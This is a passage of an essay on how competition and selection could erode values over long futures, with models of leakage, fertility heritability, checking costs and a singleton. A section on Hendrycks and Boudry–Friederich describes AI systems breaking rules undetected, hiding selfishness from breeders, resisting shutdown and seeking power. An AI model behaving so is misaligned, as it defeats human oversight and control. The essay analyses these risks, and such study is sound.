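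Preventing all such change would require banning personal experiments, enhancement and social reorganisation, and Bostrom considers such a ban undesirable in itself. He suggests a milder protection that he calls a safety pact. Before changing herself, an upload gives someone she trusts, such as an unmodified copy of herself, the power to reverse the change if her earlier self would not have approved of it.

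A pact of this kind should catch large, sudden changes. It would work less well when the new mind is much cleverer than its overseer, since the overseer might not understand the new mind's reasons or notice that it was lying. If each overseer is a copy from just before the latest change, a long series of small, acceptable changes can also lead to values that the first copy would have hated. Keeping the first copy as the permanent overseer avoids this, but that copy would also block changes that came from better reasoning.

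### What a small leak does

Suppose that in each generation, 1% of the resources still serving a lineage's original aims pass to successors with changed aims, and none return. After t generations, the share still serving the original aims is 0.99^t, or 37% after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500.

If 0.5% of the resources held by changed successors also return to the original aims each generation, the original aims still hold 48% of resources after 100 generations, and their share eventually settles at one third. The flows balance there because 1% of one third equals 0.5% of two thirds. Bostrom says that preserving eudaemonic values requires a return flow at least as great as the loss. Any steady return flow will eventually match the loss, but a weaker flow leaves the original aims with a smaller share.

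Selection can also limit the damage if the changed successors are less competitive. With the same 1% leak and no return flow, if changed successors' resources grow 5% less per generation, the share held by agents with the original aims settles at 80%. But if Christiano is right, changed successors who still plan well will grow just as fast as faithful ones, so selection won't reverse the leak. His argument implies that a value needn't be outcompeted, but it also makes faithful copying more important.

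The number of generations matters more than the number of years. Hanson's colonists might need a billion generations to cross 10 billion light-years. A lineage could then lose at most about one part in a hundred billion per generation and still keep 99% of its resources on the original aims. Sandberg's probes, which stop once every billion years, would need only about twenty generations, so they could lose up to 0.05% each time. But a probe that keeps learning may change more in the billion years between stops than copying would change it.

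### Agents that do not mind what their successors want

Checking a successor's aims takes resources. One essayist argued online in 2022 that this gives an advantage to agents that are happy for any successor to have power. Such agents can adopt a promising new design at once, while others must first make sure that it shares their values. Similarly, an agent that fears its copies will turn against it may make fewer of them.

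People already make trade-offs like this. Some donate money while they are young because they fear they will later lose the desire to give. Some devout people avoid unfamiliar ideas that might weaken their faith. Both protect their present values but may lose wealth or knowledge. Countries have taken the opposite risk by founding colonies that later broke away, some of which became very influential.

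The best amount of checking depends on what it saves. Suppose that a lineage with no checks loses 10% of its resources to changed successors each generation, and that each 1% of its resources spent on checking halves the loss:

| Spent on checking | Lost to changed successors | Left for the original aims, before growth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 5% | 94.1% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 95.6% |
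| 3% | 1.25% | 95.8% |
| 4% | 0.625% | 95.4% |

The lineage does best by spending 3% of its resources on checks and accepting some drift, because catching more drift would use more resources than it saved. A rival that counts every thriving successor as its own spends nothing on checks and, by its own standards, loses nothing to drift. If both start out equal and their resources otherwise grow at the same rate, the careful lineage will have about 1.4% as much as its rival after 100 generations.

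The essayist calls agents autopoietic, or self-making, if their actions tend to increase the number and influence of agents like themselves. The definition concerns behaviour, so an agent devoted to making paperclips could qualify if it spread successfully. Autopoietic agents will come to control the future almost by definition, but the definition doesn't settle how closely their successors will resemble them. Selection favours faithful copying because agents that make closer copies leave more descendants that closely resemble them, but it also favours some carelessness because skipping checks saves resources. The essayist expects a balance short of perfect fidelity, and guesses that copying will be less faithful where agents can grab unclaimed resources or try radically new designs.

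Even the rival that tolerates differences in its successors' values has to pass on that tolerance. If some of its successors become selective about their own heirs, they have lost the tolerance, just as another lineage might lose its altruism. But tolerance is probably easier to preserve than a detailed set of values, because far more possible successors would count as acceptable.

Several replies defend the idea that competition won't determine agents' values. One proposes that an AI could keep its goal in a separate component and improve everything else around it. The essayist answers that today's powerful systems don't have such a clear separation, and that a component labelled "goal" may produce different behaviour when the rest of the system changes. A neural network with the goal of making paperclips may have no understanding of how its billions of internal settings produce that goal,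 so it couldn't identify what to preserve.

Another reply is that a mind of any ability could, in principle, have any goal. Even if so, some goals may be harder than others to build into a successor. Machines might also keep their values stable because they needn't die and can inspect one another's minds. The essayist responds that the human societies that enforce their values most strictly are not the most powerful today. This comparison is fairly weak, since harsh governments have other disadvantages, such as people fleeing them.

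The best objection came from a reader who argued that checking a successor's values would soon take trivial effort. A civilisation that takes stars apart for energy could check a successor many times over using almost none of its resources, and it would have a strong reason to, because a hostile successor might attack it. The first AI to design its own successor might need a lot of resources to work out how to preserve its goals, but later upgrades would be easy once it had solved the problem. The essayist replied that checking gets harder as minds become more capable. A superintelligence could probably check a human-sized mind in five minutes, but another superintelligence might be much harder to check.

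Their disagreement depends on whether the share of wealth a lineage spends on checking keeps falling. If it spends 1% in the first generation and half as much in each later one, all its checks reduce its resources by about 2%. If the share never falls below 0.1% per generation, the lineage eventually loses almost everything to rivals that don't check. The reader's view seems more likely once technology stops improving, because a lineage could then keep using a design it had already tested. The essayist has a good case while new kinds of mind keep appearing. The essayist judges, without a supporting calculation, that there is a more than 30% chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely.

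If the argument is right, it implies a disadvantage for fanatics as well as altruists. An agent that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips has to check its successors as carefully as anyone. This makes Crawford's worry about fanatics less serious over very long periods, since a movement that tolerates no change in its doctrine will find it hard to adopt new kinds of mind.

### Do large families produce large families?

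Nobody has observed lineages of planning machines, but demographers have studied whether people pass on a preference for large families. This is a useful test case because the preference directly affects how many children a person has.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, predict that births will recover. Most children come from larger-than-average families. If half of all women have one child and half have three, the average woman has two. But three quarters of the children grow up in families with three children, so the average child's family has 2.5. If children partly inherit their parents' tendency to want more or fewer children, the next generation will want slightly more than the last.

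Let f be the average number of children per woman, θ the average size of the families that children come from, and h² the heritability of fertility, meaning the fraction of the variation between people that comes from genes. Then the change in one generation is

h² × (θ − f).

In the example, with a heritability of 0.3, the average would rise by 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 children.

Twin and family studies in countries with low birth rates mostly put the heritability of fertility between 0.2 and 0.4. Collins and Page also cite Danish data in which people with at least four siblings made up 8.8% of a generation but had 15.1% of its children. They replaced the United Nations' assumption that fertility settles around a long-term average with a heritability of 0.3. With this change, the median projection for 2100 rose from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion people.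 As Hanson notes in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, world fertility in their projection starts to rise again around 2060.

Much of this result comes from Collins and Page's assumption that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when births occur independently at a steady average rate. In that distribution θ is always f + 1, so the formula adds 0.3 children per generation whatever the starting level. In the model, fertility in countries that have completed the shift to small families can therefore only rise, apart from random variation. Collins and Page acknowledge that they assume no new shocks or lifestyles that would lower birth rates, and they cite work showing that a steady supply of new lifestyles can keep fertility low.

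The research note that Assadi mentioned makes the case against relying on inheritance. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, divide women into a high-fertility and a low-fertility type. Let F be the number of daughters that a high-fertility woman has, and p the chance that each daughter stays in the high-fertility type. If daughters of low-fertility women never switch, the high-fertility type shrinks whenever

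p × F < 1.

Leakage is a problem here too. A group that averages 1.2 daughters per woman but keeps only 80% of them shrinks by 4% each generation.

Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which daughters can switch from either fertility type to the other. High-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom are also high-fertility. Low-fertility women have an average of 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom become high-fertility. The population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, even though about three quarters of its women are high-fertility. Mothers and daughters still resemble each other, so a researcher who looked only at this resemblance might wrongly predict growth.

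In this model a child can abandon her parents' way of life completely, whereas in Collins and Page's model she inherits some of their tendency and otherwise follows her country's average. Recent evidence better fits a model that allows complete abandonment. Arenberg and colleagues studied 48 mostly developing countries with about 45% of the world's people and found falling fertility in all but two. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city, and found that fertility fell in every group. Collins and Page could answer that their prediction is about what happens after such declines, which these data can't yet show.

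American religion is the clearest example of leakage cancelling an advantage in births. Religious women in the United States have more children than other women, but the share of Americans who call themselves religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019, because the extra births didn't make up for the people who left.

Selection also acts on how well groups retain their children as members. Bostrom cites a figure of nine children per woman for the Hutterites. A group with that birth rate has about four and a half daughters per woman, so it would grow even if three quarters of them left. Arenberg and colleagues accept that a group with enough births and few enough departures could eventually drive population growth. Such a group might succeed partly by isolating its children from outside ideas, so selection could favor strict control over values as well as a desire for large families.

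The two models concern the size of the population, while value erosion concerns the share of the population that holds each value. In Arenberg's example, members of the high-fertility type have more than three times as many daughters as everyone else. Selection makes the type common, but leakage keeps its share at about three quarters. A large growth advantage therefore needn't lead to complete dominance if values pass imperfectly between generations. This gives slow-growing values some protection, as long as people keep returning to them.

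### Would human breeders produce selfish machines?

Unlike with children, people decide which artificial agents to build and copy. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition will gradually take this decision away from people. He claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

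Hendrycks illustrates this with companies that give their AI systems goals and limits on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its AI never to break the law, while a careless one tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and sometimes more, so it tends to make more money, and competitors copy the careless company's approach. As the systems prove useful, people check their decisions less often, and eventually AI systems design their own successors. Hendrycks expects changes to come as fast as the hardware allows, perhaps thousands of times an hour, so the original designers' intentions would soon stop mattering.

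Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean more than a desire to survive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, describes selfish traits as those that expand AI's influence at humans' expense, so an AI can be selfish without wanting anything for itself. For example, an AI that helps people build cleverer systems that are harder to understand counts as selfish because it reduces human control.

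Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they think this shows very little. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders killed aggressive animals or stopped them from reproducing. Selfishness is common in the wild because animals that look after themselves leave more young. When humans control reproduction, the traits that spread depend on what the humans want.

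Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated because people decide which systems to develop, release and discard. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch and borrow ideas from competitors, while animals mostly inherit small variations from their parents. Domesticated animals and machines can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could deliberately breed lethal machines. But Boudry and Friederich see no reason to expect AI to be selfish by default.

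Their argument depends on whether breeders can detect the traits they are selecting against. Suppose that breaking rules makes an AI 10% more profitable, and that owners discard any AI they catch doing so. If they catch one rule-breaker in twenty each generation, rule-breakers multiply by 1.10 × 0.95, or about 1.05, relative to honest systems, so they spread. If owners who dislike rule-breaking just as much catch one in five, the figure is 0.88, and rule-breakers die out.

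A clever AI might also hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would need to be selfish already to have a reason to hide it, so this can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last without the designers reacting. Their argument seems too quick. A system with no selfish motive might break a rule by accident, and buyers who saw only its good results would then copy whatever had led to them. The rise in false claims in El and Zou's experiment was a small example. But the training produced no desire for survival or power, so the experiment supports Hendrycks's claim about weak limits much more than his claim about selfish drives.

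Boudry and Friederich point out that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers want to survive their flights. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, though critics had feared that rivalry would produce cheap and dangerous reactors. But unlike a plane crash, a slow change in an AI's aims might do no visible damage for years. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and because engineers understand its inner workings poorly. They reply that for most of history, breeders managed to produce tame animals without understanding genetics.

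The two sides agree about what would happen if AI systems went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich think many generations of this would probably produce machines that sought dominance and resisted being switched off, but that highly intelligent machines might plan their own development and so escape blind selection. Such planning would reduce the role of accident within each lineage, but selection between lineages would continue because machines with different plans could still grow at different rates.

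Planning might also lead machines to seek power even if selection never shaped them, since an agent can't achieve most goals if someone switches it off. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry says this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. But even a perfectly tame AI could compete hard on its owner's behalf, and selection would then act on the owner's ambitions through the AI.

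## How bad would an eroded future be, and what would make it a catastrophe?

A value can lose its influence without anything terrible happening. Few people today regret that chivalry no longer guides kings and generals, although a medieval knight might have thought this a disaster.

Bostrom counts his two scenarios as existential risks, meaning threats of extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could achieve. Some of these risks, such as a nuclear war that killed everyone, would end the world with a bang. He calls the loss of values to competition a whimper, because it would happen gradually.

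Value erosion is a catastrophe in this sense only if it meets four conditions:

1. The loss lasts.
2. It affects most of the resources that people could have used.
3. What replaces human values is worth much less.
4. A better future was possible.

If human values lost their influence for 10,000 years and then regained it, the interruption would take up only one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future. The loss would be much greater if competitors had meanwhile used up irreplaceable resources, such as galaxies.

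The second and third conditions work together. Suppose that value is proportional to resources, competitors take a fraction q of all resources, and each unit is worth v times as much in their hands as in ours. The fraction of value lost is then

q × (1 − v).

If competitors take 99% of everything, the loss is about 10% when they do 90% as well with it and 99% when they produce nothing of value.

The fourth condition matters because people can't lose a future they could never have had. A listener asked Carlsmith what would happen if a civilisation that had limited competition met aliens that hadn't. He said it would lose to fully grown power-maximisers, or get caught in something like an arms race. If such aliens were already on their way, our values might disappear whatever we did. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that we won't meet any aliens.

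There is no obvious point at which a loss becomes drastic. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against Bostrom's Maxipok principle, under which people who care equally about all times should prioritize reducing existential risk above everything else. Maxipok would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless, but Forethought finds the arguments for this inadequate. Erosion could easily produce something in between. If competitors permanently took 30% of all resources and made nothing good with them, few people would call it an existential catastrophe, but the expected loss would be as large as that from a 30% chance of extinction.

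### Extinction and shrinking shares

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one kind of agent can outcompete another. In the usual sense, the winners gradually take the losers' resources until the losers die out. In the other, the losers survive, perhaps in the same numbers as before, but their share of the population and its wealth keeps shrinking.

Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster because it would be a tremendous loss of opportunity, even though a village of eudaemonic agents would still have its music and friendships and might be no poorer than before. He compares the fitness maximisers to a fire, because they consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have used for something better. Strict property rights might protect what the village already owns. The villagers might also settle some new territory, but the fitness maximisers are more efficient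 and would eventually get to the rest first. Protecting only what humanity already owns would save almost nothing, since we hold at most one of the roughly 10^22 stars we might reach.

Later in the same paper, Bostrom says that other agents can be a benefit even if they reduce the eudaemonic agents' share. His aim is to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents own, or at least to keep that total above zero. This is consistent with calling a shrinking share a disaster only if the share shrinks because others take resources that the eudaemonic agents would otherwise have had. Suppose the villagers own 100 acres and would eventually have settled another 900. If fitness maximisers take the 900 acres first, the villagers end up with a tenth of the land they would have had. Now suppose the 900 acres were a desert that the villagers could never have farmed. Robots irrigate it, and trade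 with the robots makes the villagers rich enough to buy 50 acres of it. Their share of the farmland falls from 100% to 15%, but they now own 150 acres instead of 100.

A falling share is therefore bad when competitors take resources that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have used. This will usually happen in a race for unclaimed stars, because nobody else can have a star that competitors have taken.

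### How much is 1% worth?

The size of the loss also depends on how value grows with resources. On one view, twice as many stars can hold twice as much value. On another, each tenfold increase in the number of stars adds the same amount of value. On a third, value grows in proportion to the number of stars until a civilisation has a galaxy of 10^11 stars, and further stars add nothing. The table shows how fully human values would be realised on each view, as a percentage of what would be possible with every reachable star.

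| Share of stars | Number of stars | Proportional | Same gain per tenfold increase | Levels off at one galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10^22 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 10^20 | 1% | 91% | 100% |
| A millionth | 10^16 | 0.0001% | 73% | 100% |
| A trillionth | 10^10 | almost 0% | 45% | 10% |

Falling to a 1% share of resources is nearly as bad as extinction if value is proportional to resources, but it is no loss if value levels off at one galaxy's worth, because a 1% share would still exceed that.

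There is some evidence that individual people are closer to the middle view. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2024) cites research finding that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of satisfaction. But a civilisation with more stars could create more people instead of making the same people richer. If each additional happy life is worth as much as the last, value is still proportional to resources. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive, understand the universe and produce great art might be content with a single galaxy. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers both views on which value has an upper limit and views on which it doesn't.

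Even someone who would be content with a galaxy should care whether the decline stops. If the total number of stars is fixed and a civilisation that starts with 10^20 of them loses 0.1% of its holdings each year, it will have a single galaxy's worth of stars after about 21,000 years and one star after about 46,000 years.

Value may also level off for good things but not for bad ones. Many people who see little point in a second galaxy of happy lives would still think that two galaxies of misery are twice as bad as one. For them, a 1% share is enough only if nothing terrible happens in the other 99%.

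Christiano's suspicion that altruists with 1% of resources would create most of the future's value sounds reassuring, but if value is proportional to resources, it implies that the future as a whole would be very poor. Suppose altruists produce 1 unit of value from each unit of resources, and everyone else produces v. With 1% of resources, altruists produce more than half of the total only if

0.01 > 0.99 × v,

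so v must be below about 0.01. The whole future is then worth less than 2% of what altruists could have made of it. Further erosion would also be very damaging. If the altruists' share fell from 1% to 0.1%, between about 45% and 90% of the remaining value would disappear.

### What would competition keep?

Whether v is that low depends on what competitors would keep for their own reasons. Carlsmith imagines a world under constant selection for agents that value power and growth for their own sake. He thinks this world may have more value than people often assume, because the agents would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep getting cleverer. The common assumption is that it would be worthless, because competition would settle on one highly optimised strategy and eliminate everything else. He also came to regret calling the agents "locusts", which makes them sound like pests.

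The usual argument for pessimism is that two things which normally increase together stop doing so when something optimises hard for only one of them. For example, pupils who learn more usually get better marks. But if a school will close unless its marks rise, its teachers may drill pupils on old exam papers, and marks can then rise while learning falls. Competition rewards power in the same way, so we should expect joy or beauty to survive only where power depends on them.

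One listener doubted that even intelligence would survive, because a superintelligence might release a mindless blight in every galaxy it reached. Carlsmith replied that a blight might do well for a while but would struggle against clever rivals or unfamiliar problems.

Consciousness may be hard to separate from intelligence. Carlsmith considers the possibility that any mind is conscious if it can model the world, model itself and examine its own thoughts. Competitors need those abilities, so they would then have to stay conscious. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) gives similar reasons. There are signs that consciousness evolved more than once among animals, and it seems useful for planning and working with mental images. The author thinks it moderately likely that most intelligent civilisations are conscious, but admits that this may only reflect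 a lack of imagination.

On the other side, Carlsmith compares consciousness to holidays. A demanding employer gives staff just enough time off to keep them productive, and would prefer staff who needed none. Likewise, if an unconscious system could do the same work as a conscious one with less energy, competition would favour it. The evidence from animals doesn't rule this out, because animal brains are all made of neurons, and Bostrom's outsourcing scenario depends on machines being free of the limits of neurons.

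Pleasure seems less secure than consciousness. Some people hope that pleasure comes with getting what one wants, so a world full of successful agents would contain plenty of it. Carlsmith finds this harder to believe than the corresponding claim about consciousness. People can pursue something effectively without enjoying it, as patients do when they take bitter medicine. A capable planner could likewise gather resources because they serve its goals, without enjoying it.

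Another view is that satisfying preferences is good even if no one enjoys it. Markets satisfy preferences well, so a listener suggested that market competition might reward goodness. Carlsmith answered that markets satisfy the preferences of whoever has money. Two unconscious machines, one that wants staples and one that wants paperclips, could trade very successfully. Their economy would be good if all satisfied preferences are good, but someone who cares about conscious beings may find nothing in it to value.

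### Does competition produce friendship?

Cooperation is the value most likely to survive, since it often helps those who practise it. Vallstrom gives the example of two pairs of foragers. In each pair, one forager finds plenty of food and the other finds nothing. The first pair share, so both live. In the second pair, the lucky forager keeps everything and the partner starves. When the luck later turns, the forager who shared gets food from her partner, but the one who kept everything has no partner left and also starves. Sharing works well here because extra food is worth much more to someone who has none than to someone who already has plenty. Vallstrom argues that AI systems subject to evolution would face the same pressure to cooperate.

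Vallstrom also predicts that people will cooperate more as they become richer and safer, but the experiments he cites have mixed results. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. People refuse unfair offers less often when the sums are larger. He counts this as cooperation, but it might only mean that people put up with unfairness when they would lose a lot by refusing. In some experiments, people gave away a smaller share of larger sums, or became more willing to lie as they stood to gain more.

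Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, extends the argument from cooperation to values. Humans evolved under fierce competition and developed love, friendship, curiosity and a sense of justice. Affection binds allies, play helps animals explore, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Many other animals have similar drives. If competition produced these values once, he thinks it might produce something recognisable again among many competing AI systems.

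Millidge says this would happen only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, because a much stronger agent can ignore the others' objections. They must have something to gain from one another, be able to communicate, and meet often enough to remember who cheated. They must also be unable to calculate everything. Rules such as "do not steal" save people from working out the consequences each time, and an agent would not need the rule if it could always work out when stealing would benefit it.

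He accepts that AI systems might not meet these conditions. Some might become far more powerful than others. Two machines that each want only one thing have less to trade than people, who want many things at different times. Machines might also merge instead of cooperating, or read one another's minds so well that cheating became impossible. In the last case they might cooperate much better than humans do, but the values that people evolved to discourage cheating would no longer have a purpose.

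The sharpest objection came from a LessWrong reader of the talk, who distinguished caring about a friend for her own sake from being friendly because it is useful. As a child, he had learned to ask his parents for lifts, and he dropped the habit as soon as it stopped working. Agents who cooperate only because it pays will drop their allies just as easily when betrayal pays better. The reader didn't consider this real friendship, whether the agents calculated the benefit each time or acted from habit. Another reader compared such agents to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but don't matter for their own sake. This reader thought a world containing only corporations would be a dead one.

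A reply in the discussion conceded that competition doesn't always produce goodness, and claimed only that it can, as it did in human evolution. But human evolution worked on animals that couldn't plan far ahead, and making them care about friends for their own sake was a good way to get them to cooperate. A capable planner can get the same benefits without caring about friends in this way. So although the human case is good evidence that competition can create friendship, it gives us little reason to expect the same among superintelligent machines.

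By Christiano's argument, friendship could survive among such machines even if competition no longer created it. An agent that loves its friends would cooperate in mostly the same situations as one that only values them as useful, so selection would favour neither one strongly. The two would behave differently only when an agent could gain by betraying a friend. In those cases, love would be a disadvantage unless others could recognise it and preferred loyal partners.

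Cooperation among the powerful may also do nothing for the weak. One reader pointed to how humans treat other animals. Cooperation made humans powerful enough to build factory farms, and pigs cannot punish them for it. If humans became the weaker party, the world could be very cooperative and still have no place for them.

### Would the universe be monotonous?

Millidge doubts that competition leads to sameness, which is part of what people dislike about a universe full of paperclips. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same from place to place, yet no single species has driven out all the others. One reason he gives is that an organism has limited energy, so getting better at one thing makes it worse at another. Each new species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it. And once a species becomes common, its rivals gain more from evolving ways to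 beat it, which makes its success harder to maintain.

Carlsmith also thinks a world of power-seekers might be full of change and diversity, although it might instead converge on one best design. Convergence seems more plausible across galaxies than in the ocean if the galaxies are far apart and pose the same problems, since a winning design could spread by copying and face few rivals after it arrived.

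The value of variety also depends on what varies. A thousand species of plankton make the sea more interesting to a biologist, but if nobody were conscious, it is hard to see who would benefit from the variety. The same mechanism favors rare ways of competing rather than rare ways of life, so it would help a rare human value only if those who held it also competed in an unusual way.

Another listener suggested that competition might produce good things that nobody has thought of yet. Carlsmith doubted this, because most specific things don't come about unless something makes them. He would need a reason to expect power to be connected to these unknown goods.

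### Could it be worse than an empty universe?

An unconscious economy would have neither value nor suffering, but a conscious one might contain enough suffering to be worse than nothing. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay describes several ways in which an advanced civilisation could cause suffering without intending to. It might run detailed simulations of evolution, in which countless animals die in pain soon after birth. It might plan for war by simulating battles accurately enough for the simulated soldiers to feel pain. Its software might contain small learning programs that suffer ("suffering subroutines"). If these were useful, a competitor that didn't care about suffering would have no reason to remove them.

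The author gives about a 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented, even with humans or their descendants in control. This is a personal estimate that counts only suffering, and a future with more suffering than today's world could still be good overall. The main argument is that living things on planets capture only a tiny fraction of their stars' energy. A civilisation that captured most of it could run vastly more minds, so total suffering would rise unless suffering became extremely rare among them.

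Value erosion would make this worse by removing the people who might object. The essay includes a simple calculation that compares settlement by humans with settlement by aliens. Suppose compassionate settlers cause half as much suffering as indifferent ones, so they cause 0.5 units and indifferent settlers cause 1. If there is an even chance that compassionate values lose control, expected suffering is

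0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Half the benefit of starting with compassionate settlers is lost. The author suspects an even chance is too optimistic, given how often power has changed hands on Earth. The figures are only illustrative, and compassionate settlers might reduce suffering by much more or much less than half.

People who weigh suffering against happiness disagree about whether competition has produced a good world so far. Hanson says in *Earth a Status Report* that animals with brains have existed for at least half a billion years and that their lives seem, on average, to have been worth living. He gives no argument for this, and it is far from obvious. A fish may lay a million eggs, and in a stable population only about two of the young survive to replace their parents. If the others can suffer before they die, the average could be very bad. Carlsmith suggests that our feelings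 about nature might indicate how we should feel about a locust world. Some people see nature as a mixture of good and bad, while others see little in it to celebrate.

The comparison with nature may be too pessimistic in one way, because future competitors could cause less needless death even if they were no kinder. Fish produce many young because they can't plan which will survive. But an agent that can copy itself has little reason to make a million copies and lose nearly all of them, except in something like a space race, where launching many doomed probes might help it win.

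### Accepting that values change

Hanson doesn't think ordinary competition would be a catastrophe. He credits competition with everything that has ever gone right among living things. Natural selection has shaped our minds and preferences for billions of years, and he is grateful for the result. He expects it to keep changing his descendants, including their values, and regards modest "value drift" as good enough.

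One of Hanson's examples is a future in which people communicate so much by text that they stop talking aloud and gradually lose interest in music. They still enjoy art, but mostly in other forms. He doesn't find this terrible, and certainly not terrible enough to justify desperate measures. He also asks what people want to preserve when they say they want to preserve human values. Few would insist that their descendants share their taste in clothes. But if only a wish for descendants must survive, competition doesn't threaten it. Anyone who fears value erosion has to choose a standard between these two, and he sees no clear reason why everyone should choose the same one.

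This challenge is fair, but it has at least a partial answer. Someone who would accept the loss of music might still insist that future beings be conscious and enjoy their lives, because then whatever else those beings valued would do somebody some good. Hanson's own forecast, that our descendants will directly want more descendants, also goes well beyond a change in taste. If they wanted nothing else, the change would be much greater than the loss of an art form.

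The history of life is also weaker evidence than it looks, because evolution shaped the standards by which we judge it. We would probably approve of much of what it produced even if other outcomes had been far better. Bostrom warns against the related mistake of thinking that agents deserve the world's resources because they are fitter. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would think that made the outcome good.

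The essayist who argued in 2022 that competition may go on shaping values indefinitely guessed that a future run by competing successors would be about 10% as good as one in which humans stayed in control. This estimate falls between the empty universe and Hanson's acceptance. The essayist expected the successors to resemble an unknown alien species, but to be better than machines that want only paperclips, because a process like our own evolution would have shaped them. The essayist also thought people could make this future better by deliberately creating successors whose lives they would consider valuable.

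A future worth 10% of a human-led one meets the third condition for a catastrophe, since it loses nine tenths of the value. But the 10% is an average. The successors might be certain to achieve a tenth as much as humans, or they might have a one in ten chance of doing as well as humans and otherwise produce nothing of value. A human-led future might not be very good either. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that futures in which humanity survives are worth only 5% to 10% of what they could be. If that is right, a future run by competing successors would be worth about 0.5% to 1% of the best possible.

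Hanson's strongest argument concerns the fourth condition, that something better was possible. Alexander hopes to create a single powerful AI to protect human values. Hanson fears that trying to do so would be extremely risky, and that any single system in control of everything might decay, destroy itself or forbid expansion into space. Suppose that an attempt to control competition either succeeds completely or leaves a future worth nothing. If unrestrained competition would lead to a future 10% as good as success would, the attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of success. If that future would be 70% as good, the attempt needs more than a 70% chance. The required chance is higher still if failure could bring a future worse than nothing, such as a permanent tyranny.

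## What could stop value erosion, and what would that cost?

Nobody would need to control competition if eudaemonic agents could protect themselves in an ordinary market, by investing in whatever is most productive and later spending the returns on lives they enjoy. Bostrom notes that we don't usually think governments should tax investment to make people consume more. But he gives three reasons to doubt that markets would preserve eudaemonic agents.

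### Where markets could fail

Property may not stay secure. Powerful fitness maximisers might take eudaemonic agents' wealth in a coup or a series of small raids, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour fitness maximisers. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to have the advantage. Even perfect courts protect only existing property, which does not yet include the stars.

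Preferences may also change. A market supplies what people will pay for, so if the owners of wealth or their heirs stop caring about music, the market will stop supplying it.

The other reason is the free-rider problem, in which people leave others to pay for something that benefits everybody. Suppose that each of a million people would pay $100 to ensure that eudaemonic life still exists in the distant future, and that a conservation fund could do this for $10 million. If everyone gave $10, everyone would be better off. But if one person's $10 raises the chance of success by only one in a million, that increase is worth a hundredth of a cent to her, so she keeps her money, and everyone else does the same.

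This problem affects people who want eudaemonic life to continue somewhere, since none of them can ensure that alone. It matters less to people who want as many happy lives as possible, because their money adds happy lives whatever others do. Insecure property threatens both groups.

### Keeping rivals out or changing what pays

Bostrom sees only two possible remedies. People could prevent fitness maximisers from arising, or they could change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents are the fittest in at least some niches.

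He thinks prevention can't work by itself, because minds would still change as they learned and some people alive today would choose to live as fitness maximisers. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population. Prevention could still help where the danger is clear and easy to avoid. For example, a law might forbid building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

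Laws and customs already affect which families and firms grow, and a society could use them to change which agents selection favours. Bostrom rejects describing this as "helping the weak and unfit", since a society's rules partly determine who is fit. In his scenario, uploads outsource parts of their thinking. A government could ban the practice, but this would give up a lot of useful work. He prefers to tax it and subsidise minds that remain whole. Uploads would then outsource only the tasks for which outsourcing brought the greatest gains.

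The tax might be fairly small. In the earlier example, fitness maximisers' wealth grows at 4% a year and eudaemonic agents' at 3.6%, because they spend a tenth of their income on pleasure. Suppose each group owns half of all wealth. A 5% tax on the fitness maximisers' income, paid to eudaemonic agents who reinvest it, would make both groups' wealth grow at 3.8%, so their shares would stop changing. If eudaemonic agents owned only 1% of all wealth, a 0.1% tax would preserve their share.

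### Why Bostrom thinks this needs a singleton

Suppose a country with the 5% tax has an equally rich neighbour that is full of fitness maximisers and has no such tax. The first country grows at 3.8% a year and its neighbour at 4%, so the first country's share of their combined wealth falls from half to about 13% after a thousand years and 0.3% after three thousand. The policy has stopped selection among the country's citizens but not between countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside rivals to fall behind.

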